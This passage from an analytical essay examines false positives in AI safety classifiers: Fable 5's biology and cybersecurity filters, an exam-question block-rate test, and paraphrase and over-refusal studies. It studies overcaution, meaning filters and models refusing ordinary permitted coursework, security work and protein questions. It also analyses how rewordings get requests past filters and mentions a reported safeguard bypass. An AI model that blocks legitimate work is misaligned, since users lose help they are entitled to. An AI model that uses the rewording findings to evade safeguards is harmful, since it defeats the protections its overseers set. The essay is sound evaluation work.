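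Disputed labels can make a filter look worse than it is. GLiGuard flagged some prompts that the benchmark had labeled safe, including "How much is a fatal dose?" and a request to find a hit man. Zaratiana and colleagues reasonably side with the filter on these. They also found harmless prompts labeled unsafe. The benchmark Aegis 2.0 labels "Are you doing well today?" unsafe because the annotators had judged the whole conversation it came from.

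Even a few wrong labels matter when error rates are low. If 100 of 10,000 test prompts labeled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect filter will flag those 100 and appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. That is twenty times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer two-stage filter.

Zaratiana and colleagues infer that GLiGuard's actual false positive rate is lower than its benchmark results suggest. This doesn't quite follow, because they re-read only cases where the filter and the label disagreed, and correcting those labels can only improve the filter's score. If GLiGuard had flagged a harmless fragment that was also mislabeled as unsafe, the benchmark would have scored it as correct, and they would not have re-read it and found the false positive. They also don't say how many labels were disputed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

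### The biology filter at launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it routed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, an arrangement it calls a fallback. Its previous filters had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work.

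One of its examples concerned adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Its newest models did better than specialised protein models, even without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a filter would have difficulty determining whether a technical question about a shell protein was meant for that or for gene therapy.

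Anthropic wanted to release Claude Fable 5 quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it went further, saying it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the filter. By the company's own account, a broad rule, a wide margin and dual use all affected the filter from launch.

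The launch announcement also reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As in the example of the pharmacy students, a low overall rate can hide a very high rate in a single subject, so the safeguards could still have blocked nearly all biology.

Users who did ask about biology noticed the over-blocking. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that it became a running joke, and that various users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. These reports show that the false positives were real and disruptive. They can't be used to estimate how often this happened, because people are more likely to post about a block than about an ordinary answer. They also can't show the cause, since a user whose question about cell division is blocked sees the same notice whether the filter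 reacted to a word, applied a rule against biology or had a very low threshold. Users could report these blocks because Anthropic notified users of them, whereas it concealed some interventions against the development of rival models, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

### The 120 exam questions

A systematic test is more useful here than a collection of complaints. The exam-question test mentioned earlier, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, appears to date from June 2026, when the launch filter was still in use. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from the MMLU benchmark and sent each question in a separate session, with the same instruction to reply with only the answer's letter. The filter on Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of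 them through the same software.

| Subject | Blocked | Block rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

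The last column gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which are wide because the samples are small. For high-school biology, the lower limit is 78%, the block rate *q* at which 15 blocks in a row would have a probability of 2.5% (*q*¹⁵ = 0.025). The intervals assume that the tester drew the questions at random. The first 15 questions in a file may not be typical of the subject, so the real uncertainty is larger.

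The tester made much of the fact that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, and concluded that it "fires harder on introductory teaching content". If true, this would be awkward for the safety-margin explanation, because virology is closer to biological weapons than a school lesson on natural selection. But the gap is not firm. Across the two subjects the filter blocked 26 questions and passed four, all of them in virology. If the subject made no difference, the probability that all four would fall in virology is

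C(15, 4) / C(30, 4) = 1,365 / 27,405 ≈ 0.05,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* items from *n*. The opposite result, with all four in school biology, would have been equally surprising and has the same probability. Fisher's exact test adds the two and gives a *p*-value of about 0.10. So if the two subjects had the same underlying block rate, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. With 30 questions per subject and the same block rates, the *p*-value would have been about 0.005, so a slightly longer test could have settled the matter.

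The gap between school biology and college medicine is better supported. The same calculation gives a *p*-value of about 0.006, or about 0.04 after multiplying by six, the number of possible pairs among the four subjects where the filter blocked anything. A filter that blocked almost all biology would produce this gap if some of the medicine questions didn't count as biology.

The design rules out several surface features as the reason the filter blocked some subjects and not others. Every question had the same layout and called for a single-letter answer. If Fable 5 reasoned at length before answering, it would presumably have done so most in mathematics, where the filter blocked nothing. The questions did vary in length, but one of the blocked questions was a single line asking how long muscles take to rebuild their phosphocreatine, an energy store, after intense exercise.

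A single suspicious word is also an unlikely cause. Other blocked questions concerned natural selection among giraffes, the use of infrared light to study organic molecules, and the number of phases that can coexist in a mixture of three components. They share no obvious vocabulary, but they belong to biology, chemistry and medicine, the fields Anthropic had said it would mostly block. Dual use and disputed labels probably don't explain these blocks, because few people would think the giraffe question could help someone make a weapon, or dispute that it was harmless.

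At launch, Anthropic chose to block nearly everything in biology. It did not try to separate mentions of a biological concept from biology research, and the tester fairly observed that the filter did not seem to distinguish them. A filter that learned Anthropic's intention perfectly would have blocked all 15 school biology questions, so the blocks alone do not show misgeneralization.

Only cases in which the filter departed from the intended rule could be evidence of misgeneralization. For example, it might block a probability exercise because the exercise was about bacteria. The test included no questions of that kind. The filter did depart from the rule in the other direction by letting four virology questions through, but Anthropic had promised to block only "almost all" biology, and four passes out of 15 are compatible with a true block rate as high as 92%.

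The results also cannot distinguish a broad rule from a safety margin. Blocking in biology was so complete that it showed no decline for questions further from danger. The block rate was only 60% in chemistry and 53% in medicine. These lower rates could mean that the filter gave lower scores to questions further from danger, as expected with a safety margin, or that it did not recognise some questions as part of the forbidden category. Determining which explanation is right would require the filter's scores or an independent rating of how close each question came to danger.

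None of the 120 questions triggered a block on Opus 4.8, which shows that neither the questions nor the testing software caused the blocks on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's earlier models already had narrower filters against biological weapons. The false positives appeared with the wider filter on Claude Fable 5.

The tester noted that a block in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produced an error message instead of a fallback to another model. One such error can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. This may be what some users meant when they said sessions had stopped partway through a task.

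### The August revision

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of the biology filter. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

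The new rule is much closer to what ordinary users need. Anthropic expects far fewer fallbacks when people ask about laboratory results, symptoms or coursework, and says healthcare professionals will get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers these subjects dual use. Anthropic also expects some false positives to remain within the safety margin.

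About 85% of the biology fallbacks under the launch filter no longer happen, but that figure counts all fallbacks, including correct ones. If the new filter still catches everything its rule covers, at least 85% of the original fallbacks concerned content that Anthropic is now willing to allow. The launch filter's precision would then have been at most 15% under the August rule, although nearly all the same blocks were correct under the June rule. The figure is therefore a good indication of how much broader the June rule was than the August rule, provided that the new filter isn't missing much.

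Anthropic changed the rule and the training data together, so its announcement does not show that the old filter had learned something wrong which the new training examples then corrected. Even a classifier that used no proxies would block far less biology once its designers allowed school biology. The launch filter could also have relied on proxies that the new examples removed. The 85% figure combines any such effects, and Anthropic has published nothing that would let anyone separate them.

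Anthropic could separate the effect of the new rule from that of the new training examples by keeping the old examples, changing only their labels to match the new constitution, and retraining the filter. If the retrained filter reduced fallbacks by 80%, most of the improvement would have come from the rule. If it reduced them by only 30%, most would have come from the new examples, which would make a learned fault in the old filter more plausible. Anthropic would also have to keep the threshold fixed, or choose it by the same procedure each time, because a higher threshold reduces fallbacks without any new learning.

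The diagram accompanying the announcement raises the same difficulty. It places requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful and shows the filter's boundary moving towards the harmful end, which gives up some of the safety margin. Anthropic also states that the classifier has become better at detecting subtle differences between benign and dual-use queries. That would be a different kind of change, because fewer harmless requests would sit close to harmful ones on the line, and false positives could fall without more harm getting through.

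To tell these apart, we would need to know what share of harmful requests the filter missed before and after the revision. Anthropic gave neither figure in the announcement and does not appear to have published them since. It says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" could cover anything from a negligible change to a substantial one. The fall in fallbacks does not show how many harmful requests the filter missed, because a filter that never triggered would also eliminate fallbacks.

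Repeating the exam-question test would be an easy way to check part of this. Under the August rule, nearly all the school biology questions should pass, while the virology questions may still fall back. If the filter still blocked the giraffe question, neither the written rule nor dual use could explain it, and a proxy or a very wide margin would be more likely. If it blocked virology more often than school biology, that would be evidence that the retrained classifier had learned the distinction in its constitution.

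When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. This is almost certainly the August figure repeated, because Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A second 85% reduction would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

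### The cybersecurity filter

Fable 5's other main filter drew similar complaints. SC Media reported in June that Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, had found Fable 5 rejecting anything even loosely connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. It also reported that Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the filter. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that his routine incident response and forensics work had gone to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be identifying cybersecurity as a subject rather than distinguishing malicious from benign activity. Another user complained that Fable 5 would not help edit the résumé of an application security architect.

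The résumé is the most suggestive of these cases. It is likely to be full of security terms and of no use to an attacker, so a filter that relied on vocabulary might well block it, and a filter that covered the whole subject would. Neither explanation fits easily with the exam-question test, in which all 15 computer security questions passed. Those questions also use security terms, so the terms alone cannot have been enough to trigger the filter every time, although the result is compatible with a block rate of up to 22% for such questions.

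The kind of work may explain the difference. The exam questions tested knowledge, whereas most of the complaints came from people who had given the model a practical task. A task may also include other material that the filter checks. For example, Palmiotti's blog post may have contained details of an attack that the complaint didn't mention.

In July Anthropic published the rule these filters were supposed to follow, which has four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malicious software. High-risk dual use includes breaking into systems for an authorised test, and Anthropic blocks this category until it can better identify legitimate users. Low-risk dual use includes finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Benign use includes secure coding, debugging and security education.

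If the same rule applied in June, it did not cause the block that Suiche reported, because secure coding is in the benign category. Anthropic attributes blocks in this category to the safety margin. That may well be correct, but the explanation is too convenient if it can cover every harmless request that the filter blocks. If a margin is the cause, blocks should become rarer as requests get further from harm. A test could compare how often the filter blocks requests involving fixes for known vulnerabilities, ordinary debugging and the résumés of security staff. If the résumés were blocked as often as the vulnerability fixes, a vocabulary proxy would be a better explanation than a margin.

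The low-risk category is harder to test because the rule does not require the filter to either allow or block these requests. Anthropic expects to allow many of them but acknowledges that it still blocks a large fraction. Blocking one is therefore not a departure from the specification, even if the user's purpose is harmless.

The origin of one increase in false positives is known. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

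This is closer to misgeneralization than anything in the biology case. Anthropic wanted to stop a particular behaviour, but the retrained filter also caught debugging, which is benign under the company's own rule. Anthropic knew about this side effect and accepted it, but did not intend it. Even so, the technique had led the model to find weaknesses in software, and programmers also look for weaknesses when they debug, so some of the extra false positives may have been unavoidable for a filter that works only from the text and the code.

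Anthropic revised the cybersecurity filter again for the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) reports that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, while Axios describes roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. The difference matters because Anthropic also changed the rule. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. Allowing requests that the old rule blocked reduces the number of interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate.

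The *System Card* provides some evidence of improvement beyond that change. Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many the filters would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, including in tasks the old rule already allowed, such as secure coding and responding to an attack. It still blocked more than Opus 5's filter, and Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks.

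According to the card, the company trained its cybersecurity classifiers by starting with harmful exchanges, adding variations that imitated jailbreaks and attacks from automated testers, and giving extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. This emphasis makes sense because large-scale misuse would happen in such tasks. But if the harmless examples did not include a similar share of long agent tasks, the form of the work could become a proxy for harm. The June reports, in which short exam questions passed and practical work did not, are consistent with this, although a filter designed to block operational help would produce the same pattern for a good reason.

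Anthropic has published more about missed requests in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5.1's filter caught every harmful example in the company's coverage test, so the reduction in false positives caused no misses on that test. An automated attacker that repeatedly tried to get past the safeguards did about equally well against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These results make it less likely that Anthropic reduced false positives simply by letting more harm through. However, the coverage test is now too easy to reveal small differences, because a filter that barely catches every example gets the same perfect score as one that catches them all by a wide margin.

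The false-positive measurement also depends on labels. A language model labelled sessions as purely defensive, and its errors would affect the result much as the benchmark's errors did for GLiGuard. If it gave that label to some attacks, the filters would appear to block more harmless work than they do. If it excluded every ambiguous session, the test would omit the requests that a cautious filter is most likely to block by mistake.

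## What a rewording that gets through shows about a filter

The exam-question test of Claude Fable 5 compared block rates across subjects. A rewording that gets a blocked request through provides a different kind of evidence, because the subject stays the same. Suppose the filter blocks a student's request for a table comparing the human blood groups, but the student gets an answer after asking for the same comparison in two paragraphs. The filter may react to tables, but these two requests alone support only a weaker conclusion.

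### The inference

Let *m*(*x*) be the meaning of a text *x*, *y*(*x*) its true label (harmful or harmless) and *V*(*x*) the filter's verdict (block or pass). If the verdict depended on meaning alone, there would be some function *g* such that *V*(*x*) = *g*(*m*(*x*)) for every text. Two texts *a* and *b* with the same meaning would then always get the same verdict, because

*V*(*a*) = *g*(*m*(*a*)) = *g*(*m*(*b*)) = *V*(*b*).

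If two texts have the same meaning but the filter blocks one and allows the other, its verdict depends on something other than meaning. If the texts are also both harmful or both harmless, one of the verdicts is wrong. When both are harmless, the wrong verdict is the block.

A rewording that gets through is a counterfactual test, since it shows what the filter would have done with the same request in another form. Comparing two wordings of the same request gives stronger evidence than finding that the filter blocks requests for tables more often than others, because people who ask for tables may also ask about different subjects.

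The test identifies the proxy only if one thing changed. The student's second request removed the table, but the answer probably also became shorter, lost its column headings and used full sentences. Any one or more of these four changes could have made the difference, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities. The student would have to undo the changes one at a time to narrow them down.

A changed verdict also doesn't show how much the rewording changed the filter's score. With a threshold of 50%, the score may have fallen from 51% to 49% or from 99% to 1%. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often paraphrasing changes the verdicts of six downloadable filters that judge chatbots' answers. For each answer, a small language model wrote paraphrases and discarded those it judged to have changed the meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase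 got the opposite verdict.

When a filter had given the original answer at least a 75% probability of being safe, fewer than 1% of answers flipped. When the probability was between 25% and 75%, 24% to 83% flipped, depending on the filter. Rewordings therefore succeed most easily when the original was already close to the threshold. Answers that a filter had confidently called unsafe flipped 36% to 75% of the time, which is more worrying, though there were probably few of them, since some of the figures are exactly 50% or 75%.

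Unusual styles had a larger effect than ordinary paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten in four styles, including legal prose and pirate talk. Among answers that IBM's Granite Guardian had confidently labeled safe, 19% flipped to unsafe. For ordinary paraphrases, the figure was 0.06% with the larger version of that filter.

Whether two texts have the same meaning is often debatable. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, one filter scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41. Both decline to answer, but only the second describes the conversation as unsafe. The filter might be responding to that difference in meaning.

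Giving every paraphrase the same verdict doesn't make a filter good, either, since a filter that passed everything would do that too. Pinneri and Louizos saw a milder form of this problem when they trained filters to give each paraphrase the average score of its set. Verdicts flipped less often, but accuracy fell, apparently because the training pushed scores towards "safe".

If a filter still blocks a reworded text, that is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. For example, with a threshold of 80%, the constructed chemistry filter would block the student's revision sheet both as a table (99.3%) and as prose (81%). The student would wrongly conclude that the table format had no effect.

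### The clean-and-paraphrase experiment

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a controlled version of this test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations, like Fomin's. They trained each probe to separate a published collection of malicious prompts from ordinary ones in Alpaca or Dolly. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were at least 98.6% accurate.

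The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, which produced prompts such as "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect harm should label these rewritten prompts harmless, but accuracy fell to between 8% and 37% across 24 combinations of language model and training data. The paper is not entirely consistent about what accuracy means here, but its account of the next step makes sense only if accuracy is the share of rewritten prompts that the probe correctly called harmless. On that reading, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them.

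For six of the combinations, GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. They were still harmless, but the phrasing no longer followed the malicious originals.

| Language model | Source of the prompts | Accuracy before cleaning | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
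| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The last two columns closely fit the formal argument. The two versions of a prompt have the same intended meaning and label, yet most verdicts differ. With Qwen and AdvBench, the false positive rate dropped from 73.6% to 0.2%. The probes' verdicts on these prompts must have depended largely on form.

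Wang and colleagues attribute the false positives to "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing and structure of the malicious prompts, but their rewriting instructions leave other explanations possible. For the cleaning step, they told GPT-4o to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones, and one of their examples was "lauder clothes". For the paraphrasing step, they asked for new phrasing and sentence structure, and for text that flowed naturally. Paraphrasing could therefore have removed odd English and resemblances to harmful words along with the patterns. It could also have changed the length of the prompts, since the instructions didn't say to keep it the same.

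A reverse test would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could rewrite harmless requests, such as questions about gardening, using the phrasing of the malicious collections but in natural English. If the probes flagged the rewritten requests, odd wording could not be the reason.

The probes also reacted to vocabulary. They flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Some of this would have happened with any unfamiliar text. In another of the paper's experiments, probes trained on Alpaca flagged 5% to 21% of the ordinary prompts in Dolly. The gap between those ranges is large enough to make the alarming words a likely cause.

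A naive Bayes classifier that counted only words and short word sequences was right on 84% to 100% of prompts held back from training. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell the collections apart, but this result doesn't show that the probes used it.

The fault does not seem specific to one kind of classifier. Two other kinds, including a small neural network, were also only about 23% to 30% accurate on cleaned prompts. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the language models whether prompts in the original collections were malicious, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers did not ask about the cleaned prompts, so we don't know whether the models would have passed them. The probes learned from at most 500 prompts per collection, far fewer and less varied than the examples a company would use, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a commercial filter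 would make the same mistake.

### Contrast sets

A rewording changes a text's form but keeps its label, whereas a contrast set pairs texts that look alike but have different labels. The best-known example in this field is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts in ten categories, including the question about the Python process, and 200 harmful prompts that resemble them. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the pairs test whether a system can distinguish intent without relying on keywords. A filter that blocks every use of "kill" will do badly on the harmless prompts.

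XSTest's harmful prompts matter as much as its harmless ones, because a filter can get a perfect score on the harmless ones just by rarely blocking anything. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a safety model for Indian languages, reports that the model refused none of the harmless prompts but complied with about 41% of the harmful ones.

Some recent filters do well on both harmless and harmful prompts. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), the filter LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones. ARBITER, the slower filter it learned from, wrongly flagged 4.8% and missed 3.0%. Both consider a safe and an unsafe interpretation of each prompt before deciding. Their results differ by only two harmless prompts and three harmful ones, too few to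 show which is better. Both had false positive rates about a tenth or less of those that Wang and colleagues found for probes on the same harmless prompts, so a learned filter need not react strongly to alarming words.

XSTest is less informative about chatbots than about filters, because someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is a refusal. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compared two ways of judging the same replies to harmful XSTest prompts. Looking for phrases that typically open a refusal gave a refusal rate of 53.5%, while a classifier called WildGuard gave 97.5%. Papers also use different sets of prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses all 250 harmless prompts and WildGuard, whereas *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 of them and a different language model as the judge. Comparing rates from different papers requires checking these details first.

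The older tests are also much less useful for current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of harmless prompts from published tests, and described the classic sets as "close to saturated". When nearly every model answers nearly every prompt, it is hard to learn what causes refusals from the few that remain.

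OR-Bench, which Anthropic used when setting its thresholds, has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. XSTest has an average of only 25 harmless prompts per category, so one extra refusal changes a category's rate by four percentage points. A larger test can show much more precisely which subjects a filter blocks, but without matched versions of the prompts, it cannot show whether the subject or the wording caused the block.

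*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gave four models 340 harmless prompts in realistic settings. Role-play, fictional privacy questions and harmless contexts drew the most refusals, and one model, Qwen2-VL, refused about half of such prompts. It also had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts, about 91%, so it may have been more cautious overall.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant new test for biology filters. The test contains 47 sets of three requests about protein design. The requests in each set involve the same task but different proteins, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. Weidener and colleagues sent every request five times to each of 19 models.

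Weidener and colleagues found that when the target was a harmless human protein, four Claude models refused 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. Nearly all the Claude refusals in the study cited safety policy, which the researchers take as a sign of a filter or a few stock refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning. They argue that a filter triggered by the names of proteins or organisms would have refused both tasks equally, so the refusals seem to depend on how directly someone could use the answer. This rules out a filter that reacts only to those names, but not one that reacts to words such as "design", and the researchers acknowledge that they would need to paraphrase the requests or remove keywords to exclude that possibility.

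The matched requests also differ in more than their level of risk. In the published sample, the harmless version asks the model to specify a protocol using a program called ESMFold, while the version with the most dangerous target asks it to outline a methodology and names a different program. Checks found no significant difference in length between the three risk levels and no technical keywords that appeared at only one level, but differences in phrasing could still affect an individual comparison.

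### A two-by-two test

Varying two features independently can separate their effects. Suppose a tester has 100 harmless biology questions and 100 harmless questions about other subjects, such as household budgets and train travel. The tester sends each question twice, once asking for a table and once for prose of the same length, which gives four groups of 100 requests. The three invented sets of results below show how many requests the filter blocks in each group.

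| What the counts suggest | Biology, table | Biology, prose | Other subject, table | Other subject, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table proxy | 63 | 9 | 57 | 3 |
| A topic rule | 71 | 68 | 3 | 2 |
| A combination of the two | 64 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, asking for a table adds 54 blocks both in biology (from 9 to 63) and in other subjects (from 3 to 57). Changing the subject to biology adds only 6, with or without a table. A rule about biology is no reason to block 57 tables about budgets and trains, so the filter has probably learned to treat tables as a sign of harm.

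In the second row, a biology topic adds 68 blocks among table requests and 66 among prose requests. Asking for a table instead of prose adds only 3 blocks among biology requests and 1 among the others. The filter evidently reacts to the topic, so a biology student who switched from a table to prose would rarely get a different result.

The constructed chemistry filter would produce the third row. Tables add 52 blocks in biology and only 2 elsewhere. A tester who used only biology questions would see 64 blocks with tables and 12 without, almost the same as in the first row. One who asked only for tables would see 64 blocks in biology and 4 elsewhere, and might mistake the result for a topic rule. A tester needs all four groups to tell the three patterns apart.

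Sending each question in both layouts makes the test much more precise. In the second row, the filter blocked 71 tables and 68 prose requests. If these came from different sets of biology questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference of 3 would be about 13 percentage points, so a moderate effect of layout could easily go unnoticed. If they came from the same 100 questions, with 67 blocked in both layouts, 4 only as tables and 1 only as prose, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

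A topic pattern can still be a fault, depending on the rule the filter is meant to enforce. The second row would show correct behaviour under Anthropic's June rule for Fable 5, but under the August rule the same counts would suggest that the filter had learned to treat biology itself as a proxy for biological weapons.

The test also does not show whether the filter blocks questions because they are about biology or because they contain words common in biology. To check, the tester could add questions that use the same words about other subjects, such as merging cells in a spreadsheet, removing a computer virus or improving the culture of an office. If the filter blocked many of these, the words would explain the blocking better than the subject would.

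### Successful rewordings that mislead

Users seldom run such controlled tests. They change a request until it works, and the version that works can give the wrong idea of what blocked the earlier ones.

Sometimes the new version leaves out information relevant to the filter's decision. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes rewording phrases at three levels. The first changes the wording but keeps almost all of the content. The second drops conditions such as the word "legally", and the third also drops details such as a filing cabinet. The second and third levels change the meaning, so a different verdict would not show that the filter had ignored meaning.

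People can change what they are asking without noticing when they reword a blocked question. A student whose question about how tetanus bacteria affect muscles gets blocked might ask how muscles contract instead. If the second question gets an answer, the filter may have been applying a rule about bacteria rather than reacting to the first question's wording. Adding information also makes the result hard to interpret, because a student who mentions an exam has given the request a new purpose as well as new wording.

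A rewording that keeps the meaning of a prompt may still change several other things at once. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined a similar problem in research on personas, where a prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Earlier studies had found that personas cause false refusals. Their study randomly combined 15 personas with nine wordings of the prompt and tested 16 models on three tasks.

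Personas did increase refusals in some models, but refusals also depended heavily on the task and the model. When rating how offensive a text was, Llama2-13B refused 87.4% of the time and the newer Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Across all models, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for that task and 1.4% for a logic task. A researcher who had tested only Llama2-13B on offensive texts would have seen refusals with almost every persona and could have blamed the personas for most of them. Similarly, a user who rewords a request and also switches models cannot tell whether the new wording got it through.

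Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, so a user who tries a different wording in a new chat also changes what the filter checks by removing the earlier messages. This second change is easy to overlook. Jordan tested nine models with questions that asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. When one harmless factual question came first, all nine were less likely to answer the same opinion question, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Most of this drop probably reflects the models' own refusals rather than separate filters, but a filter that reads the whole conversation could behave similarly.

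Instructions the user never sees can also affect whether a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues repeated some of their requests with four versions of the system prompt, the instructions a company or developer gives a model before the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of the same harmless requests, depending on the version. One version told the model to refuse when in doubt, which may account for part of the range. A user can check whether the wording or the context made the difference by sending the original wording again in a new chat.

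A rewording can get through by chance, even when it changes nothing relevant. A classifier should give the same text almost the same score each time, but a chatbot usually answers the same prompt slightly differently each time. If the filter also checks answers, it may block one attempt and allow the next because their scores fall on different sides of the threshold.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently four small models refused harmful prompts. Over five attempts, 5% to 12% of prompts got different kinds of reply at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the language model that classified the replies, and the study measured the models' own refusals rather than a separate filter. Still, a single attempt would sometimes have given a misleading result, mostly on borderline requests,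 where a small change of wording is also most likely to matter.

Imagine a filter that blocks every phrasing of a harmless request 70% of the time, purely by chance. The probability that at least one of three independent attempts gets through is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657,

or about 66%. If 1,000 people each try up to three wordings, 300 will succeed with the first and 357 with the second or third. Those 357 have all seen a block followed by a success, and each may conclude that the last change of wording solved the problem. The last wording gets the credit because people stop when they succeed. If they sent it again, the filter would still block it 70% of the time.

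Repeating both wordings is a simple way to detect this. If the new wording were no better than the old one, it would get through five times in a row with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so five successes would be good evidence that it gets through more often. The original needs repeating too, because this filter would block it five times in a row about 17% of the time, and a single block is very weak evidence.

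## Which users adapt to a filter and what their behaviour can show

A user who rewords a blocked request knows what they wanted and can usually judge whether the new wording means the same thing. The company that runs the filter has only a log, which shows that the filter blocked thousands of users and that some of them tried again. Some of those users were harmless and were blocked by mistake, while others were blocked correctly. What the company can learn from the log depends on which users try again and what they find easiest to change.

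### When a change is worth the trouble

Researchers study this behaviour as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the family home is a good predictor, but parents who know the school uses it can fill an attic with books nobody will read.

In their model, a classifier *f* gives each person a verdict of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features *x* can present different features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that maximises

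*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

A rejected person gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so they make a change only if the easiest acceptable version takes less than 2 units of effort. Someone the classifier already accepts changes nothing.

For a safety filter, +1 means that a request passes. The cost includes the effort of rewriting the request and any loss in the usefulness of the answer. Suppose that, on this scale, a student's cost is 0.3 for requesting two paragraphs instead of a table and 5 for giving up the subject. The student will request paragraphs if that gets the request past the filter, but won't give up the subject to do so.

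Someone with a harmful purpose may have to give up more to get past a filter. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malicious software. Removing the link might get the message through, but would defeat its purpose. Similarly, if a filter reacted only to what makes a request dangerous, a harmful user could get through only by asking for something less dangerous. If it reacts to a proxy for danger instead, both harmful and harmless users can get through more easily.

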